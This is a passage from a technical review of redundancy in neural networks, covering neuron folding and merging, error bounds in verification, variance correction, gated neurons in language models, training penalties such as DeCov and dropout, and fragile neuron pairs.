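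*Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any deletion of neurons from a layer, there is a folding that keeps the layer's weights at least as close to the original, provided it can keep one extra neuron. Deleting neurons amounts to replacing their incoming weights with zeros. Folding can instead put all the deleted neurons in one cluster and replace each neuron's weights with the cluster's average. The average of several vectors is at least as close to them, in total squared distance, as zero is.

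Closer weights don't guarantee closer behaviour. The proven maximum change in loss is lower for folding than for deletion, but folding could still change the loss more. On more than 1,000 trained image classifiers, Saukh and colleagues found that folding usually beat deleting the neurons with the smallest weights when both left networks of equal size. The advantage was largest when they removed many neurons, and it shrank or reversed with some training settings, such as very high learning rates with Adam, a common training algorithm.

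### Fitting the new weight to recorded activations

With a probe set, one can calculate the best outgoing weight for the remaining neuron. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activation vectors, and suppose neuron 1 stays. The next unit used to receive ah₁ + bh₂ and will now receive wh₁. The total squared error over the probe set is

‖ah₁ + bh₂ − wh₁‖²

and it is smallest when

w = a + b (h₁·h₂) / (h₁·h₁)

The fraction is the number that brings h₁ closest to h₂ when h₁ is multiplied by it. The remaining error is b times the part of h₂ perpendicular to h₁. Its length is |b| ‖h₂‖ √(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine similarity of h₁ and h₂.

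If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.99 and their outgoing weights are a = b = 1, the new weight is 1.99. The error has length √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.141, and the pair's joint output had length √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.99) = 1.995. So even at a cosine of 0.99, the merger changes the joint output by about 7%. At a cosine of 0.9, the change is 22%. These figures are for outgoing weights of the same sign. With opposite signs, the joint output may be so small that the same error is about as large as the output itself.

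In this example, adding the outgoing weights would have worked nearly as well as fitting a new one. Fitting matters more when the activation vectors differ in length. If h₂ were twice as long, adding the weights would give an error of 34% of the joint output, and fitting would give 9%.

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, use this formula with an extra safeguard. They embed small networks in planning problems, such as choosing how to produce aviation fuel, and every ReLU gives the solver another on/off variable to deal with. They merge two neurons only if

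- the correlation of their activations is at least 0.99, and
- one is on while the other is off for at most 5% of the probe inputs.

A pair of neurons can pass the correlation test but fail the other. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 100 on 10 of 100 inputs. On the remaining 90, the second neuron is off, but the first has an activation of 1 on half of them. Their correlation is above 0.99 because the large activations dominate it, yet on 45% of the inputs only the first neuron is on. This difference could matter if the neurons have large outgoing weights.

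Plate and colleagues also allow a constant, which they add to the next layer's bias. But they calculate the multiple first, as if there were no constant, so the merger can introduce error even when an exact one is possible. If h₁ = (1, 2, 3) and h₂ = (2, 3, 4), then h₂ is exactly h₁ + 1. Their rule gives a multiple of 1.43 and a constant of 0.14, which is off by 0.43 on two of the three inputs. Fitting the multiple and the constant together would give 1 for both, with no error.

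Merging is the second of three steps in their procedure. In the first, they lower the biases of neurons that are on for at most 10% of the probe inputs until those neurons are never on, provided a moderate change is enough. They then correct the next layer for the average contribution lost and delete the neurons, which loses whatever they did on those rare inputs. In the third step, they raise the biases of neurons that are almost always on, so that the solver can treat them as permanently on. In a demonstration network with random weights, the number of regions of input space within which no neuron switches on or off fell from 107 to 75 after the deletions, 65 after merging and 44 at the end. On the aviation fuel problem, the whole procedure cut solving time by 40% to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the original network's.

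### Rebuilding a neuron from several others

A redundant neuron may have no twin at all, as in the earlier example of a neuron that outputs the sum of 25 others. To remove it, one adds its outgoing weight to the outgoing weight of each of the 25. In general, if

hₙ = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + cₖhₖ

then deleting neuron n and increasing each outgoing weight wⱼ by wₙcⱼ leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

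When the equation holds only approximately, or several neurons are removed at once, the problem becomes a linear regression. For each unit in the next layer, the regression finds the bias and the remaining neurons' outgoing weights that best approximate the sum the full layer supplied. On the probe set, this works at least as well as transferring each removed neuron's contribution to a single twin, because that transfer is one of the possible solutions.

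Replacing a neuron with a combination of others can be accurate on the probe set but less accurate on new inputs. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are almost identical and the regression finds that h₃ = 100h₁ − 100h₂. Any small change in the gap between h₁ and h₂ then changes the estimate of h₃ by 100 times as much. Penalising large coefficients in the regression reduces this risk but makes the fit slightly worse.

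*Neuron Merging* (2020) finds the coefficients from the incoming weights alone. It approximates a layer's weight matrix as a smaller matrix, which holds the remaining neurons' weights, times a scaling matrix that describes how to compensate for the removed ones. It then multiplies the scaling matrix into the next layer. Because there is a ReLU between the two layers, this compensation is in general exact only if each removed neuron's weighted sum is a positive multiple of a single remaining neuron's. For example, suppose neuron 3's weighted sum always equals neuron 1's plus neuron 2's. On an input where those are 3 and −1, neuron 3 has an activation of 2, but neurons 1 and 2 have activations of 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Replacing a neuron with a combination of several others therefore calls for coefficients based on recorded activations.

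Weights can be a better guide than activations for choosing which neurons to group. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) compares several combinations of methods on ten separately trained networks that classify handwritten digits. The highest average accuracy came from grouping neurons by their weights and then using data to fit the merged neuron by least squares. Grouping by weights beat grouping by activations when few neurons were left, possibly because a limited set of recorded activations captures only part of what a neuron does, while its weights determine its response to any input.

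### How errors grow from layer to layer

Merging neurons slightly changes the next layer's inputs, so the activations recorded there before the merger are out of date. Researchers therefore usually work from the first hidden layer to the last. Plate and colleagues rerun the probe inputs through the altered network after each layer, so that they compare later neurons using current activations.

Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, tried to put a guaranteed limit on the accumulated error. They wanted smaller networks for verification, which means proving mathematically that a network has some property. Their method groups a layer's neurons by applying k-means to the activation vectors, keeps the neuron nearest the middle of each cluster, and gives it the summed outgoing weights of the whole cluster. A ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs, so the error can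 grow only through the weights and through further mergers:

error in the next layer ≤ |weights| × error in this layer + ε

Here ε is the distance between the removed neuron's activation vector and that of the neuron that replaced it. Applying the formula layer by layer gives a limit for the output.

Such limits soon become too loose to be useful because they are based on the worst case, in which all the errors push in the same direction. Suppose a unit receives 50 activations, each off by 0.1, through weights of 0.2 or −0.2. In the worst case the errors add up to 1.0, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.14. After three such layers, the worst-case error has grown 1,000-fold and the typical error about 2.8-fold.

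Ashok and colleagues found this problem in a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 300 neurons each. A program called DeepPoly took 48 minutes to prove, for 197 of 200 test images, that no small change to the image would change the label. After merging away 14.7% of the neurons, they could carry out the proof on the smaller network and transfer it to the original for 195 images, in 36 minutes. At 18.1%, the transfer worked for only 63 images. At 19.4% it worked for none, although DeepPoly could still prove the property for the smaller network on 196 images.

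The guarantee also may not hold because the distances between neurons are measured on recorded inputs, while the property concerns altered versions of those inputs. For example, suppose one neuron is off on all the recorded inputs and another has no incoming weights and can never switch on. The distance between them is zero, but a small change to an image may switch the first one on. The transfer is sound only if merged neurons stay as close on the altered images as they were on the recorded ones.

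Other verification methods don't rely on recorded inputs. According to Ashok and colleagues, Prabhakar and Afzal's 2019 method merges neurons to produce a network whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers. But Prabhakar and Afzal chose the neurons to merge at random and demonstrated the method only on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs.

Much larger reductions are possible if one gives up the guarantee and looks only at accuracy. Ashok and colleagues merged as many neurons as they could while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. In networks with six hidden layers, this removed 5.7% of the neurons when each layer had 50, 30.2% when each had 200 and 61.7% when each had 1,000.

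### Lost variance and how to restore it

Averaging also makes a neuron's activation vary less than it should. Take N neurons whose weighted sums each have a variance of 1, and let r be the average correlation between them. The variance of their average is

1/N + (1 − 1/N) r

which equals 1 only if all the correlations are 1. For ten neurons with an average correlation of 0.5, it is 0.55. The parts that the neurons share survive, and the parts in which they differ partly cancel.

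Fitting the outgoing weight by least squares causes a milder version of the same problem, because the mean square of the fitted output is never larger than that of the original. For vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9, the mean square of the pair's output falls by 5%. If ten layers in a row each lost 5% and the losses compounded, about 60% of the mean square would remain.

Jordan and colleagues noticed this loss in 2022 when they averaged the weights of two separately trained networks, and they called it variance collapse. Their correction, REPAIR, runs data through the networks and then rescales and shifts each neuron's weighted sum until its mean and spread match the originals. Wang and colleagues adapted it to merging within one network, where they also wanted to avoid using data. One of their versions multiplies each averaged neuron by

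N / √(N + (N² − N) r)

which is 1.35 in the example above. Without data they can't measure r, so they estimate it from the cosines between the neurons' incoming weights, on the assumption that the inputs to the layer are uncorrelated.

Their other version generates its own data. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store each neuron's mean and variance from training. Starting from random noise, Wang and colleagues adjust a batch of artificial images until the network's activations match those stored values. They then run the images through the folded network to reset its statistics. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, this worked about as well as REPAIR with real images, and better than the estimate from the weights. With 70% of its weights removed and its statistics corrected, the folded ResNet18 still had an accuracy above 80%, while networks pruned by deleting the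 smallest neurons were barely better than chance.

Rescaling restores the size of a signal but doesn't bring it closer in shape to the signals it replaces. In the example of ten neurons, the average has a typical correlation of 0.74 with each neuron, and multiplying it by 1.35 doesn't change that. Rescaling can even add an error. If all ten outgoing weights were equal and no nonlinearity followed, the plain average would reproduce the group's joint contribution exactly, and the rescaled one would be 35% too large. Rescaling clearly helped the ResNet18, where accuracy was highest when the variance in the last layer stayed close to the original's, but it may leave much of the damage. *Vanishing Feature* (2024), which deals with merging separate models, notes that the merged model often still performs worse than the originals after REPAIR.

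### Gated neurons in language models

In many current language models, a hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights. It multiplies two numbers together:

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The first factor is the gate and the second is the value. SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) treats the gate weights g, the value weights u and the outgoing weights as one group to be deleted together.

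Deleting such a neuron is no harder than deleting a ReLU neuron, but the formula implies that merging two of them is harder. If two neurons have the same gate weights and one's value weights are α times the other's, where α can be negative, then its activation is always α times the other's, and the merger is exact. The gate weights must be identical, not just proportional, because SiLU(2z) isn't 2 SiLU(z). Two neurons that share only their gate weights or only their value weights can have uncorrelated activations.

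Two neurons can have similar gates and similar values but less similar activations, because each activation is the product of a gate and a value. Suppose the gates of two neurons have a cosine similarity of 0.9 over the probe set, the values do too, and gates and values vary independently. The activations then have a cosine similarity of only 0.81. If the neurons have equal outgoing weights, merging them changes their joint output by 31%, compared with 22% if their activations had a cosine similarity of 0.9.

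There is one exception to the need for matching values. If two neurons have the same gate weights and their outgoing weights are proportional, one can combine their value weights instead:

a SiLU(g·x)(u₁·x) + b SiLU(g·x)(u₂·x) = SiLU(g·x) × ((au₁ + bu₂)·x)

The right-hand side is a single neuron. A search for similar activations could miss this pair, since u₁ and u₂ may be unrelated.

Averaging gated neurons is riskier than averaging ReLU neurons, because the product of two averages isn't the average of the products. If one neuron has a gate of 1 and a value of 3, and another has a gate of 3 and a value of 1, both have an activation of 3. Averaging the gates and the values separately gives a neuron with an activation of 2 × 2 = 4. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) averages gates and values separately when combining whole layers of a model. It matches neurons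 by comparing their activations after the multiplication, so that the same matching can be used for both sets of weights.

Wang and colleagues tested folding on LLaMA-7B, a gated language model that Meta released in 2023. They folded attention layers and hidden neurons in the middle and later parts of the model. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and the average score on four sets of questions. FLAP and Wanda_sp use sample text to decide which parts of the model to delete, and they do no merging.

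| Version of LLaMA-7B, 20% smaller unless noted | Perplexity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 5.68 | 65.55 |
| Smallest weights deleted, no data | 36,136 | 35.36 |
| Folded, no data | 13.33 | 50.17 |
| Folded, then normalisation layers retrained | 8.95 | 55.33 |
| FLAP | 6.87 | 61.79 |
| Wanda_sp | 8.22 | 63.00 |

In this test, folding, which merges neurons without using data, did far better than deleting the smallest weights. But it was more than 11 points worse than FLAP and Wanda_sp, which use data to choose what to delete. Wang and colleagues describe folding as only very slightly worse than the methods that use data, which seems generous.

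Saukh and colleagues folded only the hidden neurons in 18 small LLaMA-type models with 60 million parameters each. Folding gave a lower perplexity than deleting the smallest neurons in 16 of the 18 models at 20% removal, and in 15 at 50%. Even so, removing 20% by folding raised perplexity by about 45% or more in every model except one that had trained badly. In the model with the lowest perplexity, it rose from 29.25 to 44.28 at 20% removal and to 288.83 at 50%.

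Neither comparison includes a language model with ungated neurons, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the gates. Both also average the weights without any data. Fitting the outgoing weights to recorded activations would probably preserve more of the original model's behaviour.

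## Training penalties on similar neurons and on reliance on single neurons

Instead of merging similar neurons after training, one can train the network with a similarity penalty, a loss term that grows as neurons become more alike, so that fewer similar neurons form. Other methods, of which dropout is the best known, penalise a network for depending on particular neurons. A network can depend less on a neuron by having a copy of it, so these methods can increase the similarity that a similarity penalty reduces.

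### Penalties on similarity

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, proposed a similarity penalty called DeCov. For each batch of training examples, it uses the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer:

Cᵢⱼ = average over the batch of (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)

DeCov is the sum of Cᵢⱼ² over all pairs, and the network trains on its ordinary loss plus a multiple of this sum. Because of the squaring, DeCov penalizes neurons that vary in opposite directions as much as neurons that vary together.

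DeCov also penalizes redundancy that a search for similar pairs would miss. In the earlier example, one neuron outputs the sum of 25 others. If those 25 are uncorrelated and every neuron is rescaled to a variance of 1, the sum's covariance with each of them is only 0.2, but together these covariances add 25 × 0.2² = 1 to the penalty. An exact copy of one of the 25 would add the same amount.

However, training can lower the covariances without making the neurons less similar. Halving every ReLU's activation in the layer and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the output and all the correlations unchanged, but reduces DeCov to a sixteenth of its value. Cogswell and colleagues note that the penalty is zero if all the weights into the layer are zero. Weight decay limits such rescaling because it penalizes the larger outgoing weights. Penalizing correlations instead of covariances would stop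 rescaling from lowering the penalty.

Another option is to penalise similar incoming weights, for example by summing (vᵢ · vⱼ)² over all pairs of neurons. This weight orthogonality penalty can be computed without activations, and it is zero when all the weight lists are perpendicular. But a layer with d inputs can have at most d perpendicular lists, and the hidden layers of language models are often about four times as wide as their inputs. Perpendicular weights also don't guarantee different activations, as the earlier example of two equally bright pixels showed.

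Kruschke (1989), in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*, describes an early method related to these penalties. Hidden neurons suppress each other more strongly the more similar they are, until only a few fairly uncorrelated ones remain active. If the error stops falling, the suppression weakens and unused neurons can become active.

Kruschke then argued for a different approach, because a layer with few neurons is more sensitive to noise and damage. The new method keeps all the neurons and gathers them into clusters. It makes neurons that already vary together more alike, and neurons that vary in opposite directions less alike. A layer of 100 neurons in five clusters would pass on roughly five distinct signals, with about 20 neurons carrying each. DeCov would penalise such a layer heavily. But if the neurons in each cluster were close enough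 to exact copies, a researcher could merge them after training and have only five to explain. Kruschke's paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how similar the neurons would become.

### Dropout and co-adaptation

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, in which a network performs much better on its training data than on new data. For each training example, they switched off each hidden neuron with a probability of one half. After training, they used all the neurons and halved their outgoing weights, because about twice as many neurons were active as during training.

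Hinton and colleagues argue that a large network can fit a small training set in many ways, most of which fail on new data because the neurons have become tuned to one another on the training examples. They call this co-adaptation, where a neuron helps only when several other specific neurons are present. If any neuron may be missing during training, the network can't count on specific neurons to correct another's mistakes, so training pushes each neuron to be useful in many different combinations. They compare this to a theory of sexual reproduction in which the reshuffling of genes breaks up sets of genes that work only together.

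Co-adapted neurons need not be similar. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, 100 show cats and 10 show foxes. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 on both animals and raises the "cat" score by 1. Neuron 2 has an activation of 1 on foxes only and lowers the score by 1, which corrects the mistake. Their correlation is only 0.29, so a similarity penalty has little effect on them. Dropout, though, removes the correction half the time. Two identical neurons, by contrast, are as similar as possible, but each is useful without the other.

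The effect of dropout can be written as a penalty. As before, a neuron's contribution c is its activation times its outgoing weight. If dropout keeps each neuron with probability p and divides the contributions of the survivors by p, the average contribution is still c, but it now has a variance of c²(1 − p)/p. With squared error as the loss, the average loss under dropout is therefore

ordinary loss + ((1 − p)/p) × (c₁² + c₂² + … )

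where each square is an average over the inputs. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, give this result for networks with one hidden layer of linear neurons. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derive its counterpart for networks with nonlinear neurons and dropout in the last hidden layer.

In the fox example, the contributions of 1 and −1 cancel out, but their squares add up to 2, so dropout penalises the pair. Dropout also favours sharing a contribution equally between neurons. When p is one half, one neuron that contributes 1 has a penalty of 1, while two neurons that contribute ½ each have a total penalty of ½.

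Mianjy and colleagues prove that, for the linear networks they study, the best solution under dropout gives every hidden neuron equal influence, measured by the length of its incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights. Neurons with equal influence can still detect different things, but Zhang and Xu found that dropout also makes neurons more alike. If the contributions of two ReLUs must add up to a given target on every training input, the sum of the squared contributions is smallest when both are proportional to the target, which makes the neurons scaled copies of each other.

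Zhang and Xu also observed this alignment in experiments. They trained a network of 1,000 hidden neurons to fit a simple curve, choosing starting weights so that alignment wouldn't happen by itself. Without dropout, the incoming weights stayed close to their random starting values, but with dropout they gathered around a few directions. Training on very small batches, which is also noisy, did not produce this. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct directions in a ResNet-18 image classifier, counting lists of weights with a cosine above 0.95 as the same direction. Zhang and Xu point out that dropout doesn't cause alignment on every dataset.

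However, Cogswell and colleagues found that dropout lowered the covariances in AlexNet, though much less than DeCov did. *Continuous Dropout* (2019) argues that its variant of dropout is equivalent to a penalty that includes covariance. In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' networks, described earlier, dropout hardly changed the number of similar neurons.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured similarity differently. Covariance falls when activations shrink, even if the neurons' incoming weights point in the same direction, and Zhang and Xu measured only the direction. The studies also used different networks and starting weights. *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) concludes that the connection between dropout and decorrelated neurons isn't fully established, and the later results don't settle the question.

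The same procedure can prepare a network for hardware in which neurons fail. A designer would switch off random neurons during training, as with dropout, but would then test the network with some neurons missing. Suppose each neuron fails independently with a probability of 10%. If one neuron carries a signal, the network loses the signal 10% of the time. If two copies of the neuron each carry half the signal, the network loses all of it only 1% of the time, but loses half of it 18% of the time. This training protects the network on average against failures as common as those in training, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a particular combination of failed neurons.

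### How many copies are worth having

A small calculation shows what happens when both penalties apply. Suppose k identical neurons carry one signal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each has an outgoing weight of 1/k. The full output is then the same for every k. With dropout that keeps half the neurons, each neuron adds a variance of 1/k², which makes 1/k in total. Now add a similarity penalty of 0.1 for each identical pair. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is

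1/k + 0.1 × k(k − 1)/2

| Copies | Variance from dropout | Similarity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

With both dropout and the similarity penalty, the total is lowest with two copies. Without the similarity penalty, the total is 1/k, which keeps falling as the number of copies k grows, so the network does best with as many copies as the layer can hold. Without dropout, only the similarity penalty is left, and one neuron is best.

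The best number of copies depends on the strength of each penalty. Going from k − 1 copies to k reduces the variance by 1/(k(k − 1)) and creates k − 1 new pairs, so two copies are best when the penalty per pair is between 1/12 and 1/2. If dropout removes only 10% of the neurons, the variance of a single neuron is 0.11, and a second copy would reduce it by less than the 0.1 penalty it would add.

This illustration is simpler than a trained network, where neurons can be partly similar and the network can also lower a similarity penalty by splitting a function between neurons with different activations. The calculation matches DeCov with a weight of 0.1, because identical neurons with a variance of 1 have a covariance of 1. It therefore shares DeCov's weakness. If the network halves its activations and doubles its outgoing weights, the penalty per pair falls from 0.1 to 0.00625, and the best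 number of copies rises from two to six.

### What the first experiments measured

The experiments that introduced these penalties were about accuracy and overfitting. On ImageNet, Hinton and colleagues reduced the error from 48.6% to 42.4% by adding dropout to one layer. On handwritten digits, they used dropout to reduce the number of errors from 160, the best published result for an ordinary network, to about 130. They also capped the size of each neuron's incoming weights, so dropout may not account for all of the improvement.

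Cogswell and colleagues compared DeCov, dropout and the two combined. The table gives accuracy on test images and, in brackets, how many percentage points higher accuracy was on training images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty | 75.2% (24.8) | 38.5% (61.3) |
| Dropout | 77.5% (21.7) | 43.6% (43.8) |
| DeCov | 79.7% (9.1) | 40.3% (37.6) |
| Both | 79.8% (8.0) | 45.1% (27.4) |

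The gap between training and test accuracy can overstate a penalty's benefit, because it also narrows when a network does worse on its training images. On CIFAR-10, DeCov cut the gap by 15.7 points, of which 11.2 came from lower training accuracy and only 4.5 from higher test accuracy. On ImageNet, an AlexNet with dropout alone usually did slightly better than one with both dropout and DeCov, and a couple of points better than one with DeCov alone.

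Another of their experiments shows a kind of correlation that is worth removing. They trained a network to read two digits side by side. In the training pictures, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9. The test pictures had no such pattern, so a network that had learned to use one digit as a clue to the other would make mistakes. On the right digit, where the misleading clue was stronger, accuracy was 98.0% with DeCov, 97.4% with dropout and 96.8% with neither. Accuracy on the left digit varied less, from 97.9% to 98.7%.

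The two penalties seemed to interfere with each other when Cogswell and colleagues took networks trained with dropout and continued training them with DeCov. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, and they suspected that DeCov might work against the activations that dropout had produced. This would be expected if dropout encourages copies, but they didn't check for copies.

*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) reports a pilot that measured redundancy more directly. A decorrelation penalty on a ResNet-18 cut the average redundancy between neurons by 67% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy rose slightly. The result comes from a single training run.

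None of these experiments tested whether people could understand the networks better. Hinton and colleagues displayed the incoming weights of 100 randomly chosen neurons from a digit classifier as pictures. The pictures looked like pen strokes when the classifier was trained with dropout, and were hard to interpret when it wasn't. They took this as confirmation that dropout made the neurons less co-adapted. But they judged the pictures by eye, and a picture of one neuron's incoming weights can't show whether that neuron depends on others.

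Cogswell and colleagues made similar pictures for a network that compresses and reconstructs digits, and found that DeCov and dropout led to visibly different weights. The pictures also depended on how the starting weights were set. With one common method, the network without penalties seemed to have learned noise, while with another its pictures had faint outlines of digits. Some of the apparent benefit of a penalty could therefore come from the choice of starting weights.

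### Reliance on single directions

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks that rely on few neurons generalise worse. They use "single direction" to mean the activation of one neuron or of a weighted sum of neurons. They set increasing numbers of randomly chosen neurons to zero and measured how fast accuracy fell.

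Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks of one design trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels, the five that generalised worst also lost accuracy faster than the five that generalised best. Across 192 networks with various training settings, the rank correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy was 0.91. This strong correlation doesn't show that making a network robust to ablation makes it generalise.

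Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network could withstand dropout by copying the information in one direction to a few others, and that it would make only as many copies as the dropout rate required. They trained digit classifiers on true or random labels with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout. All of the networks withstood ablation up to the fraction dropped in training, but beyond that point those trained on random labels deteriorated much faster. This fits the copying explanation, although Morcos and colleagues didn't look for the copies.

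Morcos and colleagues also studied class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on the others. Ablating highly selective neurons, which look easy to interpret, did no more damage than ablating other neurons, and in the CIFAR-10 networks it tended to do less, with a correlation of −0.43. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to ablation and their neurons less selective. They concluded that methods which explain a network through its most selective neurons could mislead.

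In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablating one neuron can be misleading because of redundancy between neurons, and that another team found some benefit from selectivity when it ablated several neurons at once. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place, so Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) takes the result to mean that networks don't need selective neurons and sometimes do better without them.

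*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this by finding that selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the data. It also describes a second study by Leavitt and Morcos, in which more selectivity protected networks against adversarial attacks (small input changes designed to cause errors), while less selectivity protected them against naturally occurring distortions. A penalty that changes how selective neurons are can therefore protect a network against one kind of disturbance while making it more vulnerable to another.

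### Penalties in transformers

In transformers, the design behind current language models, recent similarity penalties mostly act on parts other than individual hidden neurons. Several act on attention heads, which control where in a text each position gets information from.

*Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) describes a failure that may also be relevant to neurons. One version of its penalty pushed hardest on the attention heads that most influenced each other's learning. Some of those heads had complementary roles, such as tracking the subject and the object of a sentence. The penalty drove them apart, and performance fell on tasks that needed both, so strong interaction between heads is a poor sign of redundancy.

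Too strong a penalty can also disable the heads. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) warns that the weights that determine where a head attends can shrink towards zero, so that it attends equally to everything. DeCov has a similar weakness, since it is lowest when the activations stop varying. An extra term prevents this collapse.

*Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) uses a penalty to try to reduce false statements from models that process text in several parallel streams. The penalty pushes the correlation between matching features of two streams towards 1 and the correlation between different features towards 0, so it encourages one kind of duplication while discouraging others.

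*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) comes closest to testing weight orthogonality. It penalises overlap between the directions that represent features in a language model with two billion parameters. As the penalty increased from zero, overlap fell steadily, while accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed about the same. The penalty can apparently make features more distinct with little loss of accuracy on that benchmark, but it may still change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

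Zhang and Xu trained a small transformer on 2,048 examples from a translation dataset. Its accuracy was 49.3% with dropout and 34.7% without. Overfitting is severe with so few examples, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. It also doesn't show whether the transformer's neurons became more alike.

### Waste or insurance

The case against redundancy is that duplicate neurons hide a network's functions and make it harder to interpret. The two-digit experiment also shows that some correlations between neurons reflect accidents of the training data, and a network is better off without those correlations.

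Kruschke argued that redundancy protects against noise and damage. Brains are often cited as an example. Casper and colleagues mention a 1987 estimate by Glassman that would make at least half the neurons in the human brain prunable or redundant in their sense, and they note how well brains can recover when neurons die. On this view, a penalty that leaves one neuron per function makes the function easy to find but vulnerable to damage.

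Identical neurons protect well against the failure of one of them, but not against errors in their shared inputs, which affect both neurons in the same way. If two estimates have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the error variance by only 5%, compared with 50% if the errors are independent. Neurons that estimate the same thing in different ways therefore protect better against noisy inputs, but a similarity penalty may remove them along with the true duplicates.

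Artificial neurons also don't fail at random when a network runs as ordinary software, which weakens the comparison with brains. Copies of a neuron matter more if someone later prunes the network, stores its weights at lower precision or runs it on unreliable hardware.

A training penalty produces a different network, which is a drawback for someone who wants to understand an existing one. Evans's pruning during training has the same drawback, as does training that drives most weights to zero.

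## Pairs of neurons that work only together or only on some inputs

Removing or penalising similar neurons could leave a network with fewer copies but more complicated relationships between the remaining neurons. In a fragile pair (not a standard term), the combined effect of two neurons depends on a precise balance between them, so changing either one disrupts the output. In an input-specific pair (also not a standard term), two neurons share one function, and each handles only some of the inputs.

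The tabby and Siamese detectors in the earlier example are an input-specific pair if recognising cats counts as one function, but not if recognising each kind of cat counts as a separate function. The label therefore depends partly on how a researcher describes the task. Fragility is easier to establish, because a researcher can change one neuron slightly and measure the effect on the output.

### Copies with opposing weights

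Casper and colleagues' proof that a neuron can be redundant without being prunable rests on an extreme kind of fragile pair. Take a neuron with activation u and outgoing weight θ, duplicate it, and give the two copies the outgoing weights

(θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2

Together they contribute θu, exactly as the single neuron did, whatever the value of b. If θ is 1 and b is 99, the weights are 50 and −49. Deleting the second copy leaves the next layer with 50u instead of u. In general, Casper and colleagues show that this deletion changes the layer's output by (b − θ)u/2, so neither copy is prunable when b is large. Merging the copies adds their weights, which leaves the output unchanged because 50 − 49 = 1.

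This construction proves that fragile pairs are possible, but not that training produces them. It also relies on exact copies. When the neurons are only similar, merging them can do nearly as much damage as deleting one.

Suppose two neurons have activation vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99, and their outgoing weights are 10 and −9. Their joint output has a length of √(100 + 81 − 2 × 90 × 0.99), or about 1.67. If a merger keeps only the first neuron, the best weight for it, fitted to the recorded activations, is 10 − 9 × 0.99, or 1.09. The error is then 1.27, or 76% of the joint output's length. Deleting the second neuron without adjusting the first changes the output by 9, more than five times the length of the original output, while deleting both neurons changes it by only 1.67.

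The merger fails because the small difference between the neurons was most of the signal:

10h₁ − 9h₂ = 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 9.5(h₁ − h₂)

The difference h₁ − h₂ has a length of only 0.14, but the weights multiply it by 9.5. If the outgoing weights were 10 and 9, the neurons' joint output would be 18.95, and a merger with the same error of 1.27 would lose only 7% of it.

Rules for merging neurons often overlook pairs that work only together. According to *Adaptive Neuron Apoptosis for Accelerating Deep Learning on Large Scale Systems* (2016), a ReLU neuron can be removed with minimal change to the output if its incoming weights are nearly a positive multiple of another's. The change is small when the removed neuron's outgoing weights are modest, but it grows in proportion to them. However, a related rule in the paper, for sigmoid neurons with proportional outgoing weights, excludes the case where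 one neuron's weights are exactly the negative of the other's.

### Cancellation in trained networks

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained 4,420 small networks from ordinary random starting weights to fit numerical functions, and observed fragile pairs in a substantial share of them. In each pair, the neurons' incoming weights became more and more alike while their outgoing weights grew in opposite directions, apparently without limit. The loss kept falling, but extremely slowly. The researchers call these paths through weight space "channels to infinity".

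Two similar neurons can together compute a function that no single ReLU can. For example, suppose one neuron computes ReLU(p + 0.01q) and another computes ReLU(p), with outgoing weights of 100 and −100. Their contributions sum to 100 × 0.01q = q when both are on, and to 0 when both are off. The pair therefore outputs q when p is positive and 0 otherwise, except on the rare inputs where only one neuron is on.

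Martinelli and colleagues derive the general result for neurons with a smooth nonlinear function σ. As the two neurons converge, their joint contribution approaches

cσ(w·x) + (v·x)σ′(w·x)

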